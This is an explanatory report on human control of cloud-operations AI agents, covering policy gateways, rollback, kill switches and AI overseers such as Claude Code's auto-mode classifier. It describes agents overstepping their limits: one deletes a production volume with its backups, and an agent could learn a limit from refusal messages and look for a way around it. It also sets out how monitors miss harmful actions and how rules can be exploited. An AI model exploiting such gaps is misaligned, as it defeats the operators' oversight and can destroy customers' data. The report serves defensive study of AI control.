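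He and Yu start from the same problem. Their example is an agent that tries to end an outage by changing network rules, adding servers, replacing database passwords, rolling back a release and exporting logs. Reviewers might approve each step even though the steps together could expose private services and leak personal data. But each of the five formal properties He and Yu state for their system concerns a single contract, so preventing a bad combination still depends on the policies people write.

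### What a proof leaves out

Shawn Bice of AWS was more careful than Garman when he described Greenlight to Computertrends. He said a proof applies only to the policies and system the customer has specified and modelled, and that there is no miracle solution for AI safety. "100 percent enforcement" can therefore be true of the rules as written, but it doesn't mean the rules produce the right result.

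Bice's own example is hard to enforce in software. An airline could tell its agent never to leave a passenger stranded, which Bice calls a rule, not an instruction. But a gateway receives requests to cancel and book seats, and no request has "stranded" as one of its arguments. Someone has to turn the aim into a condition that software can check, such as not cancelling a booking until the airline has confirmed a replacement. That rule will keep many passengers from being stranded, but if a storm grounds the replacement flight, the passenger is stranded even though the agent has obeyed every rule.

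The model of the system can also be wrong. The proof about staging volumes holds only if tags describe what the volumes contain, but an engineer may have put live data on a volume tagged "staging". A model may leave out side effects too. At PocketOS, deleting the volume also deleted its backups. If a model had treated backups as separate resources, a valid proof could have shown that the agent would never affect them.

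Rules can also fail when events overlap in time. In an example from AWS that InfoQ reports, an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total. It sends three requests for $2,000 each before any of the transfers has finished. A rule that adds up completed transfers permits all three, because the total is still zero at each request, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. The two policies differ by one word, and the faulty one works as long as each transfer finishes before the next request.

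Several agents can together produce an unsafe sequence of actions even if each agent's policy is sound. If one agent may change tags and another may delete staging volumes, the first can retag a production volume as staging and the second can then delete it. A proof must model both agents to detect this. Pogorelec reports that AWS plans to add support for multi-agent systems to Greenlight, so for now customers must look for such combinations themselves.

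Finally, the enforcement software has to work. Brooker told Help Net Security that Strands Box requires users to trust more code than simpler kinds of isolation do, and that bugs in that code "could mean bypassed policy". Customers can also create gaps through configuration. If they give an agent direct access to a file, the operating system limits that access, but the policy engine neither checks nor records what the agent does with the file.

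### Whether software can predict harm

Some computer scientists have argued that no software could ever guarantee an AI system's safety. Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, showed that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will do harm. Their subject was an AI far more capable than people, but the proof applies to ordinary programs as well. It goes like this:

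1. Suppose there were a procedure Harm(R, D) that always gave the right answer to whether program R, given data D, would do harm.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program Q that first runs T on I, sealed off so that it can't affect anything, and then deletes a hospital's records.
3. Q does harm if T eventually finishes. If T runs forever, Q never reaches the deletion.
4. Harm(Q, (T, I)) would therefore reveal whether T finishes on I.
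5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to procedures that are right about every program. It still allows someone to prove that a particular program is safe, or to build a procedure that refuses whatever it can't show to be harmless. Such a procedure would refuse some harmless programs, but people may be willing to accept that.

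A gateway avoids the problem in another way. It checks each request against a set of rules when the request arrives, so it doesn't need to predict what the agent will do. The rules are written in Cedar, a deliberately restricted language that has no loops and keeps no memory between decisions. Every check therefore finishes, normally in time proportional to the size of the input.

This reply is convincing for an agent that restarts servers or changes settings. It is weaker for an agent that writes and deploys software, because one permitted request can then start an arbitrary program. A gateway can require that the program has passed its tests before release, but it can't determine in general what the program will do. Strands Box partly addresses this case by checking what scripts do as they run inside the sandbox. Code that the agent has released to a live server must be limited in other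 ways. The reply also abandons Alfonseca and colleagues' original aim, since the gateway checks only whether a request breaks a rule, not whether it does harm.

### Finite rules and the cost of refusal

A more practical objection is that a finite list of rules can't cover everything that happens in a working cloud. Default denial partly answers this objection, because the gateway refuses any kind of request the policy writers didn't think of, so they don't have to imagine every dangerous action.

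But default denial doesn't protect against a permitted request that has a new effect. Suppose a rule allows an agent to restart the shop's web servers, which was harmless when the team wrote it. A developer later starts keeping customers' shopping baskets in the servers' memory. The rule still allows restarts, but each one now empties the baskets. Podala Narasimha lists this kind of failure among the risks that remain, writing that policy "cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise". In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent makes an outage worse by repeatedly restarting a service when the fault is in a downstream database. No rule about a single restart would prevent that. Podala Narasimha relies instead on a budget for repeated changes and a circuit breaker, which halts activity automatically.

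Blocking an agent's action can also do harm. Podala Narasimha's sample rules never let an agent reduce a service to zero copies. That is normally sensible, but if an attacker has taken over the service and is copying customer data out of it, shutting it down at once may be the best response. The agent must then wait for a person while the data leaks. Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles, pero darles libertad completa* (2026) says more generally that too many restrictions make an agent less useful, while too much freedom may let it behave in ways its owner didn't expect.

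Gaps in the rules block more useful work as the number of agents grows. In the earlier example of a company with 200 agents, a policy that lacked a rule for 1% of legitimate actions would block about 60 useful actions an hour. Referring them to people would bring back the workload that the rules were supposed to remove. The company will then want to write broader rules. That can be right, since some of the refusals are mistakes, but the new rules can also be too broad, like those of the Claude Code users who allowed every Python program to avoid a single prompt.

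Agents also have to respond to refusals. Help Net Security describes an incident-response agent that may post three messages in ten minutes to Slack, a workplace chat service. When it tries to post a fourth, the refusal message includes the rule, so the agent can wait and try again later. This makes the agent more useful, but it also gives an agent that keeps looking for a way around the rule some information about the limit. AWS says that agents can neither see nor change Greenlight's rules, but including a rule in a refusal somewhat weakens the claim that agents can't see them.

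### Rules that a model drafts

Writing rules by hand is slow, so AWS offers to have a model draft them. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company that plans to use Greenlight, wants its agents to follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. Just reading 3,000 rules at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. Limits may not still be human-defined when a model writes them and a person only approves them.

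In AgentCore Policy, an administrator describes in ordinary language which tools an agent may use and when. A language model translates the description into Cedar. Software then checks that the rules refer to real tools and arguments, and automated reasoning looks for rules that permit everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions. In one of AWS's examples, a rule meant to allow refunds for customers in the gold or platinum tier instead requires them to be in both, which is impossible.

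These checks find logical errors in rules. They can't detect a rule that makes sense but isn't what the administrator meant. If she writes that agents may refund small amounts and the model turns this into a rule allowing refunds under $500, the rule will pass every check. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of results from a related product, which checks the accuracy of a model's answers, "depends on how well a policy is defined".

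Greenlight also infers rules from what agents have done before. Logs can reveal useful habits that nobody has written down, but they don't show whether an action should have been allowed. If an agent has been changing tags for months without anyone noticing, tag changes will look like normal work in the logs, and a rule learned from them might permit what the team would have forbidden. After deployment, Greenlight can analyse recent activity and propose further updates. If people routinely approve these, the limits could gradually come to match what the agent does instead of keeping it within what people want.

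AWS's defence is that people approve every rule and get help in judging it. Before accepting a change, a team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. This helps with a rule that tightens the limits, but a rule that loosens them blocks nothing new, so the reviewer needs to see what it newly permits. Cedar's analysis tools can show this by comparing two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a retailer refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products. An update adds a quantity condition, so that the refusal applies only to orders above 200. The added condition looks like a restriction, but an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old policy refused. Few people would notice this by reading the policy, but the software detects it automatically.

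Limits that people approve but do not write can reasonably be considered human-defined. Ministers sign laws that officials drafted, and executives approve contracts that lawyers wrote. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single commands, and a rule resembles a plan in that it states in general terms what the agent may do, so reviewers may be more willing to reject a rule than a command. Spending half an hour on a rule that will govern a million requests is also a far better use of a reviewer's time than glancing at each request.

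A careless approval also does more harm, because a mistaken rule applies to all million requests. Some policy languages are harder to review than others. AWS says that auditors without technical training can understand its sample Cedar policy. Brooker concedes that Dogwood policies can look hard to read and write, but points out that coding agents already write them well. So the rules about sequences, which an operations agent most needs, are the ones that a model is most likely to write and a person is least likely to understand. Approving a rule without understanding it would fail the tracing condition of meaningful human control.

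Some organisations may also have nobody responsible for deciding. Expansión reports a survey by the software vendor SAP LeanIX in which 48% of organisations lacked clearly defined responsibilities for managing agents. Bice told Computertrends that legal, finance and other teams may want conflicting rules. People have to settle these conflicts, though Greenlight can help find them.

The strongest way to keep the limits human-set would be to separate the rules from the safety properties they must satisfy. A team could write a short list of properties, such as "no agent deletes a volume that held production data when its task began", and let a model draft any number of detailed rules. Automated reasoning could then check each draft and each proposed update against the list. The system's owners would need to understand ten sentences instead of 3,000 rules. If a model also wrote the properties,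 a proof would show only that the rules satisfy machine-written limits.

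## Undoing actions and stopping agents automatically

People can't review every action, and a gateway can't check whether a permitted action is wise, so some mistakes will get through. A cloud team can limit the damage from each mistake by confining it to a few machines, noticing it quickly and reversing it. A team that can do this reliably has less reason to make agents wait for approval.

### When an action can go ahead without approval

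The argument for letting agents act without approval is that an occasional mistake may do less harm than constant delay. Approval delays every action, including the correct ones, and tired reviewers still miss many of the dangerous ones. But the argument holds only if a wrong action can do little damage, someone or something soon notices it, and the team can fully reverse it. An action can appear to meet these conditions when it doesn't.

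A company has to limit the total damage from its agents' actions as well as the damage from each action, because small losses add up. If an online shop loses ten orders when a restart fails, few people would insist on approving restarts. But the 200 agents in the earlier example take 6,000 actions an hour, and if 1% of those failed in this way, the company would lose 600 orders an hour.

Some damage stays hidden. If an agent switches off a nightly backup to free up capacity, no errors appear and no customers complain. The team may find out months later, when it needs the backup.

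Reversing an action also doesn't always reverse its effects. Engineers can restore an old network setting in seconds, but that won't recover the sales lost while the network was down.

Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points*, a training page for engineers, sorts actions by reversibility and blast radius. An action is reversible if people can undo it completely and without permanent consequences. Its blast radius is the most damage it can do if it goes wrong.

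| Reversibility | Blast radius | The most an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Act alone |
| High | Medium | Act once a person approves |
| Low | Low | Act once a person approves |
| Low | Medium or high | Suggest the action, which a person then carries out |

Adding a tag to a group of resources affects nothing outside that group, so an agent could do it without human approval. Microsoft treats deleting a secret from Key Vault, its store for passwords and other credentials, as irreversible. It also tells engineers to expect their agents mostly to inform and suggest for the first few months, so the agents would take little "action at machine speed" during that time.

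The table has no row for actions with high reversibility and a high blast radius, such as restarting all fifty of a shop's servers. It also leaves out how quickly people would notice a mistake, which matters in one of Microsoft's own examples. Engineers can in theory reverse a change to a production pipeline's settings, but they may have only seconds between noticing the error and feeling its effects.

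### How far a bad change spreads

The damage from a fault that spreads at a steady rate is

D = min(B, r × (t_d + t_s))

Here r is the rate of harm, t_d is the time to detect it, t_s is the further time to stop it, and B is the blast radius, the most damage possible.

Suppose an agent is applying a faulty setting to 2,000 servers at 5 per second, and monitoring software raises an alarm after 60 seconds.

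| What stops the change | Calculation | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| A person, 5 minutes after the alarm | 5 × (60 + 300) | 1,800 |
| Software, 5 seconds after the alarm | 5 × (60 + 5) | 325 |
| A cap of 50 servers per batch | Blast radius of 50 | 50 |

The automatic stop spares 1,475 more servers than the person does. But 300 of the 325 servers that still receive the setting got it before the alarm sounded, so a faster stop would spare at most 25 more. Raising the alarm after 30 seconds instead of 60 would spare another 150.

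The cap works through staged rollout, in which the agent changes one batch, waits long enough for faults to show, and continues only if that batch stays healthy. At 5 servers a second, the agent finishes a batch of 50 in ten seconds. If it waits only 20 seconds between batches, it will have changed 100 servers and be about to start a third batch when the alarm sounds. If it waits a full minute, the cap holds, but updating all 2,000 servers takes about three-quarters of an hour instead of less than seven minutes. That delay hardly matters for a routine change but could matter a great deal for an urgent security fix.

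Other mechanisms change other parts of the formula. A rate limit lowers r by restricting how many actions an agent may take in a given time, though it slows good changes as much as bad ones. A circuit breaker shortens t_s by halting activity when a measurement crosses a threshold, for example when more than 2% of customers' requests fail. A kill switch cuts an agent off, and either a person or software can trigger it. Rollback, which restores an earlier version or setting, shortens the time servers stay broken but doesn't reduce the number affected. The formula doesn't include that time, although fifty servers broken for a day may matter more than a thousand broken for a minute.

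The formula also assumes a constant rate, whereas in the flash crash the selling could speed up as trading volume rose. B can be wrong too, since a batch of 50 servers is a poor limit if the other 1,950 depend on one of them. None of these ways of interrupting a change would have helped PocketOS much, because its agent deleted the storage volume with a single request.

### STRATUS: undoing a repair that fails

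Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system of agents that repairs cloud faults without human approval and undoes any repair that leaves the cloud in a worse state. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it, repair it and, if necessary, undo the repair. The system scores the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|

where |A| is the number of alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Each repair follows three steps:

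1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It carries out a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, the change stays. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues prove that, between repairs, the severity never rises above its level when the agents first detected the fault, because each repair either ends in a state at least as good as the one it started from or returns the system to that starting state. But the proof doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a bad software image, and customers would feel the severity climb from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15.

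The proof also assumes that undo works perfectly. STRATUS therefore refuses any action that has no matching undo, or replaces it with one that can be undone. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult in practice, particularly when a change affects an application's own data or systems outside the cloud.

Using OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems (69.2%) in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated faults. The best competing agent solved 46.2%. In ITBench, another set of simulated faults, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent.

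Undo accounted for much of STRATUS's success in AIOpsLab. It solved two of the 13 problems with one attempt at each, three when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts, and nine when it could do both. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference suggests that failed repairs often leave a system harder to fix.

The ITBench result is weaker than it looks because, in eight of the problems, STRATUS restarted the failing components one by one and the simulated faults did not return. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting. *STRATUS* is also typical of research in this area, where the evidence for rollback and related practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of studies on cloud reliability.

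A bad repair can also lower the severity score. If an agent speeds up a shop's checkout page by switching off the fraud check, alerts and broken commitments go down, so STRATUS would keep the change.

### When two agents change the same machine

STRATUS lets only one of its agents change the system at a time. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict that can arise without such a rule, in which one agent tries to remove a virtual machine permanently while another tries to delete it and create a new one in its place.

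Suppose B deletes the machine first. A's request to delete it then fails because the machine is already gone. B creates the replacement, and A, still retrying, deletes that too. Each agent acted reasonably given the information it had. The error message showed that A's request had failed, but not that another agent was replacing the machine.

Rollback can erase changes that other people have made. Suppose an agent records a system's state at 2:00, an engineer repairs something at 2:03, and the agent undoes its own work at 2:05. Restoring the whole recorded state would erase the engineer's repair. STRATUS reduces this risk by restoring only the resources its agents changed, but the repair could still be lost if the engineer changed the same resources.

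Making every agent wait for a single lock would prevent such collisions but would also delay the many changes that don't conflict. Li and colleagues are building a system called CloudWeaver that locks only the resources a change affects. An agent trying to delete a network would have to wait while another agent created a machine inside it, but work elsewhere could continue. CloudWeaver would also inform an agent which other agent's intentions conflicted with its own, so that it could revise its plan instead of retrying. The results so far are preliminary.

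### Automatic repair in Microsoft's network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair a live network. Malik works for Microsoft Azure Networking and says the system runs at "a major cloud provider" with millions of customers.

Before the agents change a device, software works out which services and customers would suffer if the change failed, whether spare equipment could take over, and whether other work in progress would add to the damage. It blocks any action whose predicted impact exceeds a set threshold and refers it to a person. Other limits control how often agents may act and how many devices they may affect at once. The system saves each device's configuration before changing it, then monitors the device for a set period and restores the old configuration if checks fail.

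The agents start by giving advice. As their record improves, they are allowed to act with prior approval, and later without it. Circuit breakers can reverse these steps. If the agents fail too often on one kind of incident, they lose authority for that kind, and if failures rise across all kinds, the whole system can go back to giving advice. This is less drastic than a complete shutdown, since the agents can still help engineers with diagnosis. But a breaker based on failure rate trips only after some failures have occurred, so it offers little protection when even one failure is unacceptable.

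Malik reports that the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human intervention, in minutes instead of hours. They made needless repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these visibly affected customers. Malik also claims "zero critical incidents" under the heading of safety.

All these figures come from the system's own developer, and the text doesn't give the numbers of incidents, actions and devices needed to judge them. It gives the share of actions rolled back only as "a small percentage". The number of actions matters a great deal for the claim of zero critical incidents, because if n independent actions produce none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. That would be one in 100 after 300 actions, or one in 100,000 after 300,000. The 90% figure applies only to familiar faults, which are the easiest to automate,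 and Malik says that people still handle new and unusual ones.

Even so, the paper describes an unusually complete set of limits on damage, including a requirement that every action be reversible. That requirement may be realistic for network settings, which the system can save and restore, but many other cloud operations can't be reversed.

### Deleted data, leaked secrets and payments

Companies can make some deletions reversible by delaying them, as Railway now does. But this protects the data only if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends, and customers must keep storing data they meant to delete. Restoring a backup recovers only the data saved in it, so later orders or messages may still be lost.

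Agents can also test changes on a copy of a database, so that mistakes don't damage the original. MarketBeat reports that AWS has previewed a feature that gives agents isolated copies of a production database with sensitive data masked. Testing this way would catch a command that deletes the wrong table, but it might not catch one that fails only under real customer traffic.

Engineers can't undo a leak. If an agent posts a password publicly, they can replace the password, but they can't take back what a stranger has already read. A circuit breaker can limit the number of records that get out, but only if it detects the copying, and a leak may cause no errors or slowdowns. STRATUS's severity score, for example, could stay the same throughout.

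Payments are only partly reversible. A company can often refund a mistaken charge, but the refund is a second transaction and does not erase the first. The customer may already have paid an overdraft fee or missed a rent payment. If the money went to a stranger, the company may not get it back.

### Retrying after an outage

An agent may have no confirmation that its action took place. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion column, raises this problem in discussing the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026. The outage lasted about 24 hours and disrupted email and other services. Microsoft traced it to a hidden software fault that surfaced when network traffic changed and gateway capacity fell. No agent caused the outage, but the column discusses what agents might have done when the connection returned.

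Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent orders medical supplies just before the connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but its confirmation never arrives. A staff member calls the supplier and learns that the boxes are already on a truck. When service resumes, the agent's records still show the order as unconfirmed. The hospital may pay for two shipments if the agent tries again, but other urgent orders may arrive late if the hospital stops all its agents to be safe.

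*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure in simulated business systems by letting an action succeed and then withholding the confirmation. When the program running the agent simply resent the request, it duplicated the action in 53% of trials with two small open models, 66% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Better models didn't solve the problem, since the missing information was outside the model.

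The standard remedy is idempotency, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect. The agent attaches the same identifying key to every attempt at an order, and the supplier's system ignores any request whose key it has already processed. In the tests with the small models, keys reduced duplicates only to 45%, because just three of the 12 tasks used a service that checked them. When Sah and colleagues gave every service this ability in a further test with the two commercial models, duplicates fell to zero. Those agents then completed 97% of the tasks they could do when nothing went wrong.

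In the four tasks where a failure interrupted a change halfway, neither blind retries nor keys led to any recoveries. Checking the state of the system before retrying succeeded in about a quarter of the trials, but all of those successes came in one cloud task. Sah and colleagues used only 12 test tasks and introduced one fault at a time, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in working clouds. The result with keys still shows that the service on the other end has to support them.

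Some cloud operations are naturally safe to repeat. An agent that asks twice for a total of ten servers still gets ten, but asking twice for ten more adds twenty. In Li and colleagues' example, repeating "delete this machine", which also sounds safe, destroyed the replacement machine.

In the real outage, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed through the weekend while Microsoft's services came back. It reopened them one by one after checks, and all were running again by Monday afternoon. A hospital could also bring its agents back in stages, letting them read records and prepare orders immediately but spend money only after staff had compared the hospital's unfinished orders with the supplier's records.

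### Automation that makes an outage worse

Each of these safeguards adds software that can fail. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the reliability writer Lorin Hochstein (2026) argues that unexpected behaviour in complex control systems contributes to the worst failures. His examples include the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

Hochstein regards an agent that repairs a cloud as another control system. A control system has to be more complex to handle more kinds of fault, and that complexity makes it harder for people to predict what it will do. The trade may be worthwhile most of the time, since Hochstein expects agents to repair many faults. But Hochstein also expects them to meet a fault they can't handle, make it worse and keep trying to repair it. By the time people step in, they have to understand the original fault and everything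 the agents have done since, and they may have to work against agents that are still making changes.

He was replying to Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea that agents should respond to incidents first and call a person only when they can't solve the problem. Tane's plan depends on the agent recognising that it can't solve the problem before it does damage. Hochstein's post is a prediction without data, but parts of his scenario have already happened in milder forms. During the AWS outage of October 2025, software meant to protect customers from faulty machines took working ones out of service. STRATUS rarely succeeded when it had to build on its own failed repairs.

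The STRATUS experiment also suggests a partial answer to Hochstein's concern. If an agent undoes each failed attempt before starting another, engineers who join late should find something close to the original fault. Limiting the number of attempts would bring them in sooner. STRATUS allows nine retries, which may be too many during a serious outage, since customers could suffer during each failed attempt. If the undo fails, engineers face the confusion Hochstein describes and have one more program to understand.

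### Kill switches

Delta Air Lines has built a kill switch for its agents. According to MarketBeat, Delta's chief architect, Brittany Doncaster, said the company designed it to block traffic to an agent within seconds if evaluation scores cross a threshold. The switch is in a gateway, so it doesn't rely on the agent to stop itself. If it works as described, it would make t_s very short. The damage would still depend on how quickly a problem showed up in the scores. MarketBeat doesn't report how long that takes, or any case in which Delta has used the switch.

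The legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that kill switches and rollback will always work on agents. An automatic kill switch requires somebody to specify in advance which events will trigger it, which is often impossible when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Rollback requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, and after an irreversible action there may be none.

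Their objection to kill switches is strongest when the trigger describes a particular cause. A team can write a rule that stops an agent when customers' requests begin to fail without foreseeing every fault, because many different faults produce that symptom. Such a rule could miss a leak or a missing backup, which may not make requests fail. A person can also press the switch for a reason nobody wrote down, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

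Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which a stop button must bring a system to a halt "in a safe state". They think it is naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically possible.

Stopping an agent can leave work half done, even if the agent doesn't resist. If a kill switch stops Agent B after it has deleted the old machine but before it has created the new one, the customer has no machine. A better design would stop the agent and then finish the current change or undo it. The program that does this needs its own access to the control plane, because the kill switch has blocked the agent's.

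The switch must also work during an outage. Eurasia Review points out that if one identity service controls the agent, the override and the backup application, they can all go down together. An engineer might then be unable to log in to stop an agent still acting on permissions it received earlier. A team can check for this by practising an emergency stop with its usual login service switched off.

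## AI systems that oversee other AI systems

An AI overseer is a model that checks another model's work. It can read an agent's actions as fast as the agent takes them and refer only the doubtful ones to a person. It can also judge cases that no fixed rule covers, such as whether deleting a server fits what the user asked for. In the earlier example of a company with 200 agents, an overseer could choose which 1% of actions people review. But the overseer is usually a language model too, so it makes mistakes, and may make the same ones as the agents.

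### From a proposed action to a decision

An overseer receives a proposed action with some context, such as the user's request and what the agent has done so far. It scores how likely the action is to be harmful or unauthorised. Software allows the action if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise refuses it or asks a person.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful action through, and C the cost of blocking a sound one. Blocking is cheaper on average when

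p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that blocking a safe restart costs $5 in delay and allowing a harmful one costs $495. An AI overseer should then block any restart with more than a 1% chance of harm. For deleting a database worth $5 million, with the same $5 cost of delay, the threshold falls to about one in a million. An AI overseer is unlikely to estimate risks that precisely, so a fixed rule or a person should decide such cases.

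Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of its approval prompts. The agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check, but most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding.

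The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent's arguments couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and found that including both kinds of text made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. Without this text, however, the classifier sometimes can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

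After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back manual approval. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's work, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier blocked the agent when it tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

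### False alarms when harm is rare

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' sessions and on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The table applies the resulting error rates to the invented company, whose 200 agents take 144,000 actions a day, again with one action in a thousand assumed to be harmful.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
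|---|---|---|
| Sound actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| False alarms a day | About 12,200 | About 575 |
| Harmful actions missed a day | 9.5 | 24.5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | 17% |

The second stage removes more than 11,000 false alarms a day but lets through 15 more harmful actions. If people spent two minutes on every alarm, the first stage alone would need 17 reviewers working around the clock, while both stages together would need one.

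Even with both stages, five alarms in six are false. If b is the share of actions that are harmful, m the share of those that the overseer misses, and f the share of sound actions that it blocks, then the share of alarms that are real is

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, the share of alarms that are correct falls to 2%, even though the classifier is just as accurate. As agents behave better, a larger share of alarms are false, and reviewers who rarely find anything wrong are prone to approval fatigue. Claude Code avoids much of this by returning refusals to the agent, which can usually retry after a false alarm without taking up human time.

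The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Coding sessions also may not resemble cloud repairs. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

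Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Because the comparison was observational, part of the gap may come from differences between the users or their tasks.

### The case for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means methods by which people, helped by AI, supervise work they could not check unaided. The case for it has three premises:

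1. Checking work is easier than doing it.
2. The overseer's errors are independent of the agent's.
3. People can check the overseer.

If all three premises hold, people could supervise a very capable agent through a simpler model they understand better. Each premise is true of some cloud work but doubtful for the rest.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

It may take hours to find out why a checkout page is slow and only a minute to confirm that a repair made it fast. But confirming that the repair broke nothing else can require as much knowledge of the system as making the repair did, and an overseer that reads only the agent's command may lack it.

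In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "make clean", a command that normally deletes temporary files. A file in each project defines what the command deletes, so it can remove temporary files in one project and source code in another. To measure the problem, they built 102 tasks in which a routine tool also did hidden damage, and paired each with a version in which the tool was harmless. They then gave one overseer different kinds of evidence.

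| What the overseer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with a report of the actual effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The software ran each command in a sealed container to record its actual effects, and reversed the command if the overseer objected. Showing the overseer predicted effects prevented slightly more harm, but it could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones only when it saw the actual effects. An overseer's accuracy can therefore depend more on the evidence it receives than on how cautious it is.

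This answers much of the objection for work on files. It helps less with cloud operations, because Wu and colleagues' method can't reverse anything that happens outside the container, such as a request to a cloud provider to delete a database. A cloud team would need a reliable preview of each change or a realistic copy of the system.

An overseer may also need to know what to check. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) gave nine models a monitoring task that a 20-line program could do perfectly, and on average they scored 39 points below the best possible result. Telling seven of them what to compare raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. But when people can describe a check that exactly, they should use a simple program instead of a model.

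In debate, another proposed method, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, still calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank such methods for agents in production. Experimenters can score a debate when the question has a known answer, which open-ended repairs seldom have.

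### Whether the overseer makes the same mistakes

If an agent errs in one action in 1,000 and its overseer independently misses 17% of errors, about one action in 5,900 is an error that gets through. More errors get through if both tend to fail on the same cases. For example, an agent may delete a live storage volume because somebody tagged it "staging", and an overseer that reads the same tag will probably approve the deletion.

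Several studies have found that models share mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer.

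Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much a panel of AI judges loses this way. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much statistical evidence as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. In this test, models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company, so buying an overseer from another supplier may help less than a customer expects. The judges were choosing the better of two answers, however, and nobody appears to have measured the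 overlap for agents and monitors in cloud operations.

Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by adding five smaller models to six leading ones, which doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Giving the overseer different evidence answers the objection better. An overseer that measured how many customer requests the "staging" volume had served that day could catch the mistake even if it was the same model as the agent.

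Human reviewers can share an overseer's blind spots too. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have refused about 16 of those 116 if their errors and the classifier's were unrelated. Anthropic reports that they refused six, perhaps because some commands looked harmless to everyone.

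### Whether people can check the overseer

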